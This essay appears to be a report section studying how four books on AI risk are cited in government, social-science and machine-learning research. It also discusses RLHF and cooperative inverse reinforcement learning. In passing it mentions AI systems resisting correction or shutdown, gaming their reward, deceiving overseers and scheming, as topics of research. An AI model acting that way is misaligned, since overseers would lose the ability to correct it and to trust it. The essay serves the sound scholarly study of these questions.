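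Ord puts the risk from AI over the next century at one in ten. If the summary uses the phrase in the analysts' sense, its sceptical experts think the risk is at least as large as Ord does. They probably don't, because the main text refers to a "very low likelihood". But a minister who checked the scale could reasonably conclude that the government's experts agreed with *The Precipice*.

The officials' position on priorities is between Bostrom's and Calo's. They say it would be inefficient to concentrate on unpredictable future risks and neglect clear present ones. They also expect work on today's harms to prepare people for some of the later ones. For example, better methods for understanding why a system made a biased decision might also help to reveal a dangerous goal. Where this is true, policymakers don't have to choose between present and future risks. Work on present harms helps less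 with a danger that appears only when a system is capable enough to evade control, because nobody can practise on that in advance.

### What Overton can add

Scholarly databases often miss citations in government reports, because governments often publish these reports as web pages or PDFs without registering them with Crossref. The UK paper is a web page with its references at the bottom, so even if it had cited all four books, their OpenAlex counts would probably not have changed.

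Overton is a database that collects documents from governments, international organisations and think tanks and records which research they cite, so it can find citations that the scholarly databases miss. Citations from a handful of think tanks that specialise in AI risk could give *Superintelligence* a high total even if no government official had read it, so a useful search would separate think tank documents from government ones.

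### Social scientists who study the worry itself

Social scientists can also use the books as arguments, as Brundage did when he accepted Bostrom's two theses. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) go further: they suppose that superintelligent AI is possible, list what would be unusual about a world with it, and work out what good policy would have to achieve there. But Bostrom co-wrote the chapter, so it shows him developing his own idea rather than another field adopting it.

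Other social scientists treat the fear of AI as something to explain. In *AI going rogue?* (2026), Jascha Bareis, Clemens Ackerl and Reinhard Heil ask what makes stories about AI escaping human control seem plausible. They work in Switzerland and Germany, partly in technology assessment, the study of what new technologies may do to society. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science for articles about AI and existential risk. They found 233, or 188 without duplicates, and narrowed these down to 81 that were mainly about the subject. At least two of the three researchers read each one.

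Bareis and colleagues restricted the search to peer-reviewed articles because they wanted work that had passed some scrutiny. This excludes all four books, which can enter the study only through the articles that cite them. They call Bostrom a key figure of reference in the articles, especially for the idea that an existential catastrophe would destroy humanity's future potential, but they base this on reading the articles rather than counting citations.

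Many of the articles estimate when AI will become dangerous or how likely a catastrophe is. One author thinks there is a 5% chance of human-level AI within a few years, and another argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make guesses look objective and give the people who offer them the status of experts on the future.

This criticism would also apply to Ord's table of risks. Ord warned about the margin of error, but people can easily quote "one in six" without the warning. Avoiding numbers doesn't solve the problem, because governments still have to decide how much to spend on a risk, and the trouble with "highly unlikely" shows that words can mislead as badly as figures.

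Bareis and colleagues also find that almost none of the articles discuss what AI development depends on, such as chips, data centres, investment and politics. They see this omission as a way of making catastrophe look inevitable. Their criticism is strong against anyone who predicts a date, because a chip shortage could delay AI development by years, but it is weaker against Bostrom's two theses, which are about what a very capable AI would do, not when somebody will build one.

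Some of Bareis and colleagues' other claims are doubtful. They describe longtermism as the view that the lives of all possible future people are worth more than those of people alive today. Most longtermists would say that future lives matter as much as present ones and could be vastly more numerous. Bareis and colleagues also say that the discussion seems most popular in the natural sciences and lacks insights from the humanities. Yet many of the authors they discuss are philosophers, including Thorstad and Kirk-Giannini, and KTH's data on machine ethics also count against the claim. They may mean that even the philosophers write in an engineering style, which would be a fairer criticism.

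This is sustained criticism of how a whole literature makes its case, so it may not count as uptake of the books themselves. Müller and Cannon tried to show that an argument like Bostrom's is invalid, whereas Bareis and colleagues mostly set aside that question and examine what the articles take for granted. The anthropologist Beth Singler, whose work is among the 81 articles, moves further from the original argument by studying "AI apocalypticism" as a set of stories that affect how people think about themselves now, and can do so whether or not they are true.

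There are few examples here, but social scientists seldom cite AI research of any kind, as Frank and others found in 2019. A low count for these books therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that social scientists had considered the arguments and rejected them.

Books also play little part in Bareis and colleagues' account of how AI risk entered politics. They begin with two documents from 2023, an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI systems and the statement on extinction that Hinton and Bengio signed. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. The UK officials cite the statement too, which is one sentence long and names no sources.

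## How technical machine learning papers cite the books

Machine learning researchers build the systems whose risks the four books discuss, but few of their papers address those risks. Of the papers that twelve AI conferences published between 2020 and 2025, under 3% were purely about AI safety. Even papers on alignment don't always cite the books. Of two influential papers that report experiments on training AI systems to do what people want, one cites *Superintelligence* in its introduction and the other cites none of the four. Three recent papers each cite at least one of the books, but they review or criticise the field instead of reporting experiments. These five papers are a small, hand-picked sample, so they show some of the ways technical researchers use the books but not how common each use is.

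### How many papers could cite the books?

Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, but modern ones cite philosophy far less and mostly cite mathematics and computer science. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019) found this in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, which used the Microsoft Academic Graph database to follow citations to and from AI research since 1950. The field has also come to rely less on psychology and cognitive science, according to *evolution of AI*, a web page by Iyad Rahwan, one of Frank's co-authors.

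A modern AI paper is therefore unlikely to cite any philosopher, including Bostrom. But Frank's study came out in early 2019, before three of the four books and before chatbots became common. A team training a chatbot has to decide what counts as honest or harmful, so it has more reason to read philosophy than a team training a program to recognise cats.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, give a better idea of how many papers might cite the books. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main language processing conferences. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to filter out irrelevant ones. They classified a paper as purely about safety if it had safety keywords but no ethics keywords.

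| Group | Papers | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Purely safety | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| Purely ethics | 2,959 | 2.9% |
| Mixed | 609 | 0.6% |
| Neither | 95,887 | 93.7% |

If every purely safety paper cited *Superintelligence* and no other paper did, 2.8% of these papers would cite it, or 3.4% if the mixed papers did too. The real share is surely far lower, since a paper on stopping a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb, for example, has no need to cite the book.

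If one in ten of the purely safety papers cites the book, that would be 287 papers, or 0.28% of the total. By comparison, about 4% of AI ethics articles cite something by Bostrom. But 287 citations would be nearly as many as the 308 that PhilArchive lists for the book, so machine learning could account for a large part of the book's citations even if very few papers in the field cite it.

Papers on other subjects can cite the books too. If one in a thousand of the 95,887 papers in the last row cited Bostrom in its opening paragraph, that would add 96 citations. Three of the twelve conferences specialise in ethics, fairness or security, so safety papers probably make up a little less than 2.8% of papers at the general conferences.

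The count also leaves out preprints, which matter a lot in this field. Two of the four alignment papers described below never appeared at a conference, judging by how they are usually cited, yet each has more than a thousand citations.

A direct count of citations to the four books should be feasible for one conference, ICLR. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, studied 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2025, found 27,843 of them in the database Semantic Scholar and retrieved their reference lists. Huang wanted to know which ICLR papers had changed the direction of later ones, so he kept only references from one ICLR paper to another, which excluded all books. Someone who kept the other references could count how many submissions cite each of the four, although Semantic Scholar may have the same trouble matching books as other databases.

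### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller's best-known result is that 83.1% of collaborations are between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. This figure measures co-authorship, not citations, and two groups can read and cite each other's work without writing papers together. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because they consider citations a noisy sign of whether one researcher has really engaged with another.

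The figures for the two groups are lower than the overall figure because a collaboration between the groups lowers both groups' figures but counts only once in the total. Of the collaborations that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% are with another safety researcher, and the equivalent for ethics is 68.2%. For every 100 collaborations between the groups, these percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of the 591 collaborations, or 83.1%, are within a group.

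The arithmetic works only if there are two groups, but Roytburg and Miller class 51% of the authors with at least two papers as mixed. They must have left these people out of this calculation or assigned them to one side. If they left them out, the 83.1% excludes the researchers most likely to work across the divide. The other authors are still divided. With 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors, only about half of their collaborations would be within a group if they chose co-authors at random.

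Roytburg and Miller also credit Bostrom and Yudkowsky with starting AI safety as a field. In their account, the 2016 research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the two writers' worries into five technical problems:

- avoiding harmful side effects
- preventing a system from gaming its reward
- supervising systems whose work is hard to check
- letting a system explore without doing damage
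- coping with conditions that differ from those in training

They connect the first problem, side effects, to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. If they are right, a paper on side effects may be indirectly influenced by Bostrom even if it cites only the agenda. But the last problem is familiar in statistics, and engineers would have had to solve it even if Bostrom had written nothing.

### An experiment that cites *Superintelligence*

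*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, by Andrew Smart and five colleagues, starts from four papers that they consider central to technical alignment. They chose the papers using their own judgement and Google Scholar citation counts, which were all above 1,000. All four papers are about learning from people's judgements of how an AI system behaves, and all four came from companies (OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic). Their corporate origin fits Frank's account, in *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications*, of industrial labs overtaking universities as the hubs of AI research.

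The earliest citation is in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, so somebody has to write down what earns a reward. This is easy for a game with a score but hard for a robot scrambling an egg. If the rule is too simple, the robot may collect the reward without making an edible egg.

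Christiano and colleagues write that this difficulty underlies recent concerns about a mismatch between human values and the objectives of AI systems. For these concerns, they cite *Superintelligence*, a *Scientific American* article by Russell, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The other three books had not yet been published.

Their method replaces the written rule with a person's choices. Three processes run at the same time:

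1. The agent acts, trying to maximise the reward that a neural network predicts.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
3. The network adjusts its predictions to fit the person's choices so far.

Learning from a choice requires an assumption about how people choose. Christiano and colleagues use the exponential model that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise, with each clip's total predicted reward as its value. If clip A's total is 2 and clip B's is 1, the model predicts that the person will pick A about 73% of the time. To allow for carelessness, they also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the figure to 71%.

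Agents learned most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks in the study with between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback, without seeing the real score. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, although it was unclear how to write a reward rule for one.

It is debatable whether this citation counts as uptake of *Superintelligence*. The book is one of 45 references and is cited once, alongside two others, in a sentence that could be cut without affecting the method or the results. But Christiano and colleagues add that communicating people's real objectives to AI systems would be a significant step towards addressing the concerns, and they then try to do this. They treat the problem Bostrom describes as one to solve, which is more than a passing mention.

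The paper draws more on Russell's technical work. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework that Russell developed with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others in 2016. The framework models a game in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward, and it is close to the proposal in *Human Compatible*.

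The 2017 method lacks an important part of that proposal, though. Christiano and colleagues train several networks to predict the reward, treat disagreement between the networks as uncertainty, and show people the pairs of clips on which the networks disagree most. This way of choosing clips was crude and made the results worse in some tasks. The agent itself maximises the networks' average prediction, so it doesn't have the uncertainty that gives Russell's machine a reason to let people switch it off.

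Two other papers on the list describe language models trained with the method. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated their models about once a week with new human judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on people's comparisons of its answers. Huang names reinforcement learning from human feedback among a few methods that reshaped AI research. If *Superintelligence* helped inspire the 2017 experiment, the book's indirect influence on later AI systems could be large, but the experiment adds only one citation to the book's total.

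### An experiment that cites none of the books

The last of the four papers is *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Askell, Bai and colleagues. They call an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, and they test simple ways of making language models more so. In one experiment, they put a 4,600-word text before each request, containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant behaves well. Large models then did better on tests of the three qualities and lost little of their ability at other tasks.

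None of the four books is among the 48 references in Askell and colleagues' paper, although all of them had been out for at least a year when it appeared. Yet Askell and colleagues begin by warning that AI could have "truly devastating results" if future systems are more powerful and more widely used. They also write that "a great deal of ink has been spilled" on what alignment means and how it might go wrong, but they cite no examples.

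They also cite philosophy. They refer readers to Gabriel's article on values and alignment for unanswered questions about whose values an AI should follow, and they cite an entry on lying in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* for the meaning of honesty. So Frank's finding about the field as a whole doesn't explain this case very well.

One idea in the paper is clearly related to Bostrom's arguments, though the paper doesn't cite *Superintelligence* for it. Askell and colleagues considered requiring a fourth quality, "handleable", meaning that the assistant responds to feedback and carries out instructions as people intended. They note that others call something similar corrigibility, and cite a 2015 technical workshop paper by Nate Soares and others on an AI with a shutdown button. Bostrom's argument about instrumental convergence is the reason to expect an AI to resist that button.

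### Three recent papers about the field

One of the newer papers helps to explain why the word "alignment" is a poor guide to who has read these books. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, a paper at that year's ICML, argue that researchers use "AI alignment" for three different goals:

- making a system do the task that its developers or users want
- preventing systems from making harmful social trends worse
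- preventing future systems from taking control

They put InstructGPT under the first goal, so research on "alignment" in that sense may be unrelated to Bostrom's worries. They add that the phrase first appeared around 2016 in research on the third goal, and that academics and companies adopted it later.

The goals can also conflict. Reducing how often chatbots make things up will please someone who wants them to spread less misinformation, but it may be less welcome to someone who fears an AI takeover, because an AI that understands its situation better can also deceive its overseers more easily.

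Jha and colleagues cite Bostrom, Russell and Christian, along with two works by Yudkowsky, for the recent history of concern about AI taking control. This is an unusual use of *The Alignment Problem*, because much of Christian's book is about biased or unreliable systems and would fit the first two goals just as well. The paper also cites Russell for the "standard view of intelligence", which defines an intelligent system as one that pursues objectives.

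The second recent paper, the study of values by Smart and colleagues, cites *Human Compatible* twice. The first citation, one in a group of four, is for the belief that aligning AI with human values can prevent a catastrophe. The second supports the claim that, until recently, hardly anyone questioned the goal of building agents that behave as economic theory describes. The paper could be citing Russell either as someone who questioned this goal or as someone who shared it.

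The third is *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of safety research by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025). In a footnote to the introduction, they cite *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice* when they connect the focus on existential risk with rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They add that many people who work on safe AI don't identify with these movements. They cite the two books as examples of a school of thought and don't discuss Bostrom's or Ord's arguments.

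| Paper | Book | Where | Claim | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | *Superintelligence* | Introduction | AI systems' objectives may not match human values | Research problem |
| Askell and colleagues | None | | | |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | *Superintelligence*, *The Precipice* | Footnote | The focus on existential risk is linked to certain movements | Passing mention |
| Smart and colleagues | *Human Compatible* | Introduction | Some people believe alignment can prevent catastrophe | Passing mention |
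| Smart and colleagues | *Human Compatible* | Discussion | The economic picture of agents long went unquestioned | Passing mention |
| Jha and colleagues | *Superintelligence*, *Human Compatible*, *The Alignment Problem* | Section on takeover | History of the fear that AI could take control | Passing mention |
| Jha and colleagues | *Human Compatible* | Section on takeover | Intelligence means pursuing objectives | Premise |

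None of these papers discusses the books' arguments as closely as Danaher or Thorstad does. The closest technical work may be Turner and colleagues' mathematical version of instrumental convergence.

The newer papers cite the books more than the two experiments do, but this isn't evidence that technical researchers are becoming more interested in the books. In any year, a paper about a field's history and assumptions has more reason to cite well-known books than a paper about training a model does.

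### Preferences in place of values

Smart and colleagues also examined what alignment researchers assume about human values. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite the four influential papers, then discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing, which left 94. At least two people read each paper and answered a list of questions about it.

| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement between readers |
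|---|---|---|
| Doesn't define or describe values | 79% | 75% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Doesn't say which people's values | 91% | 80% |
| Treats values as unchanging | 53% | 51% |

The last column shows how often two readers gave the same answer to the question behind each finding. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of about 85%, but the fifteen figures in their table average only 70%. The finding on whether values change is close to worthless because agreement corrected for chance is only 0.13, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The findings on measurement, preferences and utility are more dependable.

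The figures on human raters, the people whose judgements the researchers use in training and testing, are also inconsistent. Smart and colleagues say that 29 of the 94 papers give the number of raters, and that 77% of the papers with human raters do not. If both were true, 126 papers would have used human raters, more than the whole sample.

Still, most of these researchers evidently treat what people prefer as the goal. Philosophers such as Gabriel and Zhi-Xuan's team dispute this assumption when they discuss Russell. The researchers need not have got it from *Human Compatible*, because the 2017 experiment came two years before the book and reinforcement learning has always been about maximising a reward.

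Some of the results are unsurprising given how Smart and colleagues chose the papers. Papers that cite the 2017 experiment often use its method, which means treating a person's choices as the target and maximising a prediction of them. Smart and colleagues acknowledge this for utility maximisation. A sample of papers that cite the corrigibility paper might look quite different.

Some of the researchers acknowledged that their work left out broader questions about human values. The InstructGPT team wrote that they had aligned the model with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their own raters and researchers, rather than with human values in general. In 2023 another group, studying how to supervise models more capable than people, wrote that they did not need to settle hard questions about human values first, but only to align a superhuman AI researcher well enough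 to avoid a catastrophe.

People who hold this second position accept the problem Bostrom describes but set aside most of the philosophers' objections to Russell's solution. Whether an AI follows preferences, principles or social norms may not matter much if the aim is only to keep it from doing something disastrous, but it does matter if the same methods then determine how a chatbot answers millions of people's questions about politics or religion.

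### What peer-reviewed safety research covers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh studied which risks safety researchers work on. On 1 November 2023 they searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following citations from eleven influential ones, and kept 383 after reading them. They sorted the risks these papers address into eight types.

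| Rank | Type of risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noise and outliers | Wrong labels in the training data |
| 2 | Lack of monitoring | Nobody can tell how a system reached its decision |
| 3 | System misspecification | Developers misjudge what a system has to do |
| 4 | Lack of control enforcement | An agent's goals differ from people's preferences |
| 5 | Unsafe exploration | A robot does damage while learning by trial and error |
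| 6 | Adversarial attacks | Someone alters an input to fool the system |
| 7 | Non-stationary distributions | Conditions change after training |
| 8 | Undesirable behaviour | An AI rewrites its own code or resists correction |

The last and smallest group contains the few papers that directly discuss existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that equating AI safety with preventing human extinction is misleading, because most published safety research resembles the ordinary engineering that makes aircraft and medicines safe.

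That conclusion is reasonable for peer-reviewed papers up to 2023, but the ranking understates interest in the books' main subject. The central problem in *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible* is goals that conflict with what people want. This topic ranks fourth and is grouped separately from extinction. InstructGPT is one of the most cited papers in the fourth group.

The search terms also affect the order. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, so the search would find many papers on classifying images correctly when some labels are wrong. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh required each paper to give the need for safe AI as a motive, which removes some of these, but noise and outliers still ranked first. The search left out nearly all preprints and everything on forums such as LessWrong, where people discuss existential risk much more. It also predates recent experiments on whether language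 models scheme against the people overseeing them.

Earlier evidence also suggests that technical researchers rarely wrote about extinction. In June 2020, Critch and Krueger wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They compared their report with five earlier agendas, one of which has "superintelligence" in its title.

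Critch and Krueger took the risk of human extinction from AI seriously and examined 29 research directions that might reduce it. Bostrom's book is about machines that far surpass people, but they think an AI could cause extinction without reaching human-level intelligence. They cite a 1998 work by Bostrom for the word "superintelligence", written sixteen years before the book.

Machine learning researchers did not dismiss the danger, despite the scarcity of papers. Critch and Krueger quote a 2016 survey of people who had published at NeurIPS the year before. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. About 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks of AI, and 12% wanted less.

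## What citations can show about whether an argument was taken up

Many machine learning researchers worry about the dangers of AI, but probably few of their papers cite the four books. Whether this means the field ignored the arguments depends on why researchers cite other work, which sociologists and information scientists have debated since the 1960s. The evidence suggests that most researchers in the field did not need the books for their work, and that those who work on alignment got many of the same ideas from technical papers.

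### Debts, persuasion and symbols

The American sociologist Robert Merton thought that scientists give their discoveries away by publishing them, and that people who use a discovery settle the debt by citing its source. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, Merton (1988) calls a reference a "pellet of peer recognition" and says it gives this recognition even when the citing author rejects the claim. On this view, a low citation count in machine learning means that machine learning researchers owe the books little.

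Authors don't cite everything that influenced them, though. *Citation Analysis*, Nicolaisen's review of the debate, describes a test by the biologists Michael and Barbara MacRoberts. They read 15 papers on the history of genetics, a subject they knew, and judged which earlier works had influenced each one. Covering those influences would have taken at least 719 references, but the papers had only 216, or 30%.

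Adding up many papers makes individual omissions matter less, as defenders of citation counts reply, provided that different authors forget different things. If most people in a field leave out the same kind of source, collecting more of their papers only repeats the omission.

Nigel Gilbert, a sociologist, argued in 1977 that authors cite mainly to persuade, choosing works their readers respect, sometimes "in order to shine in their reflected glory". If so, the citation count for *Superintelligence* partly measures Bostrom's reputation among each journal's readers. A machine learning researcher who agreed with Bostrom might still prefer to cite a computer scientist, especially when critics like Calo were pointing out that Bostrom had no formal training in AI.

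Persuasion doesn't seem to be the main motive for citing, at least in the sciences. If it were, authors with room for only a few references would keep the most authoritative ones. But Henk Moed and Eugene Garfield found that in four fields, from molecular biology to engineering, authors with shorter reference lists cited proportionally fewer authoritative works.

The information scientist Henry Small suggested in 1978 that a much-cited work comes to stand for a concept. *Superintelligence* stands for several. Chesterman cites it for a definition, Christiano and colleagues for the gap between human values and machine objectives, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh for a school of thought. Two fields could therefore cite the book equally often for quite different ideas.

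These theories are compatible. When Terrence Brooks asked 26 researchers why they had included some 900 references in their own articles, they had more than one motive for about 70% of the references.

### How many citations are passing or critical?

In 1975, Michael Moravcsik and Poovanalingam Murugesan classified 706 references in 30 articles on theoretical high-energy physics. They judged 41% to be perfunctory, meaning that the article didn't need them, and 14% to be negative. The same year, Daryl Chubin and Soumyo Moitra classified the references in 43 physics articles using their own categories, and got 20% and 5%. The results differ by a factor of two or more within one discipline, so it isn't safe to apply either study's percentages to philosophy or machine learning.

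A recent study closer to this subject, *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (Sudharsan, Leto and Pacheco, 2026), examined 2,031 papers from 2014 to 2025 that use language technology to study society. At least two people labelled the purpose of each citation in a sample, and at least two agreed on the label for 950 citations. The percentages below come from the study's counts, and the row for a paper's own ideas combines two closely related categories.

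| Purpose of the citation | Works from other disciplines (413) | Works from computer science or linguistics (537) |
|---|---|---|
| Example of related work | 39% | 38% |
| Support for a claim | 24% | 16% |
| Tool or method used as it is | 13% | 21% |
| Comparison or criticism | 8% | 14% |
| Basis for the paper's own idea or method | 11% | 8% |
| Definition | 6% | 3% |

The researchers took similar numbers of citations from each section of a paper, so the shares in a typical paper would differ, but comparing the columns is still useful. Authors cite other disciplines for claims and definitions, and their own for methods. A machine learning researcher who wants a method for keeping an AI under control is therefore more likely to cite Russell's conference papers than *Human Compatible*.

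Sudharsan and colleagues also trained software to rate how deeply each paper engages with each work it cites. The software rated 64% of 34,956 pairs of citing paper and cited work at the lowest of five levels and 2% at the top two. In tests, its ratings matched people's ratings 56% of the time and were off by about half a level on average.

The ratings depend partly on how often a paper mentions a work, so a work mentioned only once is likely to score low, even if it is important to the project. The software would probably give its lowest rating to Christiano and colleagues' single mention of *Superintelligence*, although their experiment tackles the problem they cite it for.

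### Ideas that lose their source

Citations can be missing because an idea has become so familiar that people use it without naming the source, which their colleagues already know. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". For example, few physicists who write about general relativity cite Einstein's 1915 paper. Askell and colleagues may be doing something similar when they write, without citing anyone, that people have spilled a great deal of ink on what alignment means.

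In *Assessing obliteration by incorporation in a full-text database*, Katherine McCain studied how often articles used "bounded rationality", the economist Herbert Simon's term for decision-making with limited information and ability, without citing a source for it. On average, a third of the articles that used the idea in a given year had no explicit citation for it. Over 90% of the articles in the study didn't have the phrase in their database records, so only a full-text search would have found them.

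Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, looked for the same thing across physics. They used a program that learned from the text around citations which phrases belong almost exclusively to one topic, and which papers, called founding papers here, are usually cited for it. "Quantum discord", for example, is linked to a paper from 2001. They count a hidden citation when a paper uses such a phrase but cites none of the topic's founding papers.

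Researchers found 343 physics topics with hidden citations. By a rough estimate, the founding papers had 0.98 hidden citations for every ordinary one. The chance that someone who used the phrase for a topic would also cite a founding paper fell by about 20% over 20 years, and it was lower for topics that people mentioned more. The patterns in computer science were much the same.

If the books followed this pattern, age alone would not explain a low citation count, because the oldest is only twelve years old. How heavily a book is discussed could matter more. But Meng and colleagues excluded books and reviews when they looked for founding works, so they didn't measure how often authors forget to cite a book.

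They did find that authors who don't cite the original paper often cite a book or review instead, so obliteration can raise a book's citation count. *Superintelligence* may have gained citations this way, since Burden et al. describe it as bringing together ideas that Bostrom and others had already published. By Merton's standard, some of its citations probably belong to Omohundro or Yudkowsky.

The method would also work for only some of Bostrom's ideas. "Treacherous turn" is distinctive enough to point to him, but "superintelligence" isn't, because many other people have written about it. And the method would miss an author who describes an idea in other words.

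### Four explanations for a low count in machine learning

There are at least four reasons why machine learning papers might seldom cite these books.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect: researchers ignored the arguments | Little research on controlling AI systems' goals, and little worry about it | Research on the same problems, or signs of worry in surveys |
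| Restatement: technical papers passed the arguments on | Safety papers cite a few technical papers, whose authors drew on the books | The authors of those technical papers owed nothing to the books |
| Independent discovery: experiments raised the same concerns | People who had never met the arguments ran into the problems | The experimenters were looking for problems they had read about |
| Convention: the field rarely cites general books | Authors also omit other relevant books, but cite these ones in essays | Technical papers cite general books and magazines freely |

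Most of the field has neglected Bostrom's arguments, since so few of its papers are about safety or ethics. A paper on recognising faces, for example, has little reason to discuss Bostrom, so most of these omissions aren't a judgement on his arguments.

It is too strong to say that researchers as a group neglected the problem, given the concern they expressed in the 2016 survey. Some were already working on it. *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (Krakovna, 2016) lists six papers relevant to long-term safety at that year's NIPS conference (now NeurIPS), two in the main programme and four at workshops. That is very few for a conference with almost 6,000 attendees.

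The evidence for restatement is stronger among people who work on safety. Roytburg and Miller credit *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning philosophers' worries into research problems, and Christiano and colleagues cite both that paper and *Superintelligence*. A later paper that cites only Christiano and colleagues is therefore two citations away from *Superintelligence*. Meng and colleagues found such two-step paths for about 60% of hidden citations in three of the four physics topics they examined closely, but for hardly any randomly chosen references.

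Someone could run the same test on safety papers and *Superintelligence*, but they would also have to read the papers. More than a thousand works cite Christiano's experiment, so all of them are within two citations of Bostrom's book, though some may be concerned only with improving a chatbot's summaries.

Researchers also seem to have discovered some problems independently. One of the papers on Krakovna's list, by Zachary Lipton and others, is about agents that learn to avoid a disaster, gradually forget it, and then cause it again. Anyone training such agents could run into this without having heard of superintelligence. Krakovna also mentions an OpenAI demonstration of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. This is weaker evidence of independent discovery, because *Concrete Problems* had made reward hacking a research topic in the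 same year, so the team may have known what to look for.

Burden et al. date the modern period of AI safety research to just after *Superintelligence* and say the book helped attract talent and money. But they give equal credit to the rapid progress of neural networks, which began in 2012. Either cause would be expected to produce growth after 2014, so the timing doesn't show how much of it was due to the book.

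A better test would be to ask the researchers. *Status drives how we cite* (2020) asked authors how much particular references had influenced their papers. Answers ranged from the reference having motivated the whole project to the paper being "very similar without this reference". Christiano and colleagues could place *Superintelligence* on that scale, but Askell and colleagues would have to be asked about influences they didn't list. People also forget what influenced them, or never notice it.

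No study seems to have measured whether machine learning researchers avoid citing general books. If there is a convention against it, it isn't strict, since Christiano and colleagues cite a magazine article as well as Bostrom, and Askell and colleagues cite a philosophical encyclopedia. Limits on the number of references don't necessarily reduce citations of books, because authors may cite one book in place of several papers. Essays and reviews cite the four books more, as we would expect if there were such a convention, but the subjects of those essays and reviews could also explain the difference.

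Restatement therefore seems to be the best explanation for papers on alignment, while independent discovery seems to best explain papers on problems any engineer would run into. Convention may lower the count a little. Two of the ideas illustrate how restatement affects a book's count.

### Machines that are uncertain what people want

Russell's main idea appeared in technical form three years before *Human Compatible*. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan presented "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" at NIPS in 2016. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot watches an expert at work and infers what the expert is trying to achieve. In the cooperative version, the person knows that the robot is learning and can teach it. Krakovna compares this to showing a robot how to make coffee instead of just letting it watch.

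An invented example shows why the difference matters. Someone values a cup of coffee at 0.52 and a cup of tea at 0.48, and makes two cups while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 18 cups of one drink or ten cups of each.

| The person makes | Value | The robot makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two coffees | 1.04 | 18 coffees | 9.36 | 10.40 |
| One of each | 1.00 | Ten of each | 10.00 | 11.00 |

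A person who ignores the robot will make two coffees, because 1.04 is more than 1.00. The robot can tell from this only that they prefer coffee, so coffee could be worth anything from 0.5 to 1 to them. If it guesses 0.75, it will expect 18 coffees to be worth 13.5 and ten of each to be worth 10, so it will make 18 coffees. A person who takes the robot into account will make one of each, losing 0.04 at first but gaining 0.64 later.

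A researcher who wants to extend this kind of result needs the formal definition of the game, so they would naturally cite the 2016 paper. Christiano and colleagues cited it in 2017, when they called their method a special case of the framework, and they could not have cited the book because it did not come out until October 2019. The citation count for *Human Compatible* therefore understates how far Russell's idea has spread, though estimating by how much would require comparing the works that cite the paper with those that cite the book.

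Simply adding the paper's citations to the book's would be a mistake, because citing the framework doesn't mean adopting the whole proposal. Christiano's agent, for example, lacks the uncertainty that makes Russell's machine let people switch it off. Many of the people involved also knew each other. Three of the six papers on Krakovna's list, including the 2016 paper, have at least one of that paper's four authors. Another of the three is a poster by Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Russell on the harm that can come from giving robots an incentive to comply. These three papers are serious work on the idea, but they show Russell's own group developing it rather than the rest of the field taking it up.

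### From AI "drives" to theorems

Instrumental convergence went the opposite way, from general argument to mathematics. The idea began with the drives that Omohundro described in 2008. Bostrom developed them into a thesis in the 2012 article and repeated it in *Superintelligence*.

Technical researchers then worked on parts of the argument. Soares and colleagues published work on the shutdown button in 2015. In 2016, "Safely Interruptible Agents" formally defined what it means for an agent to have an incentive to obey a shutdown signal. Turner and colleagues later proved theorems about keeping options open.

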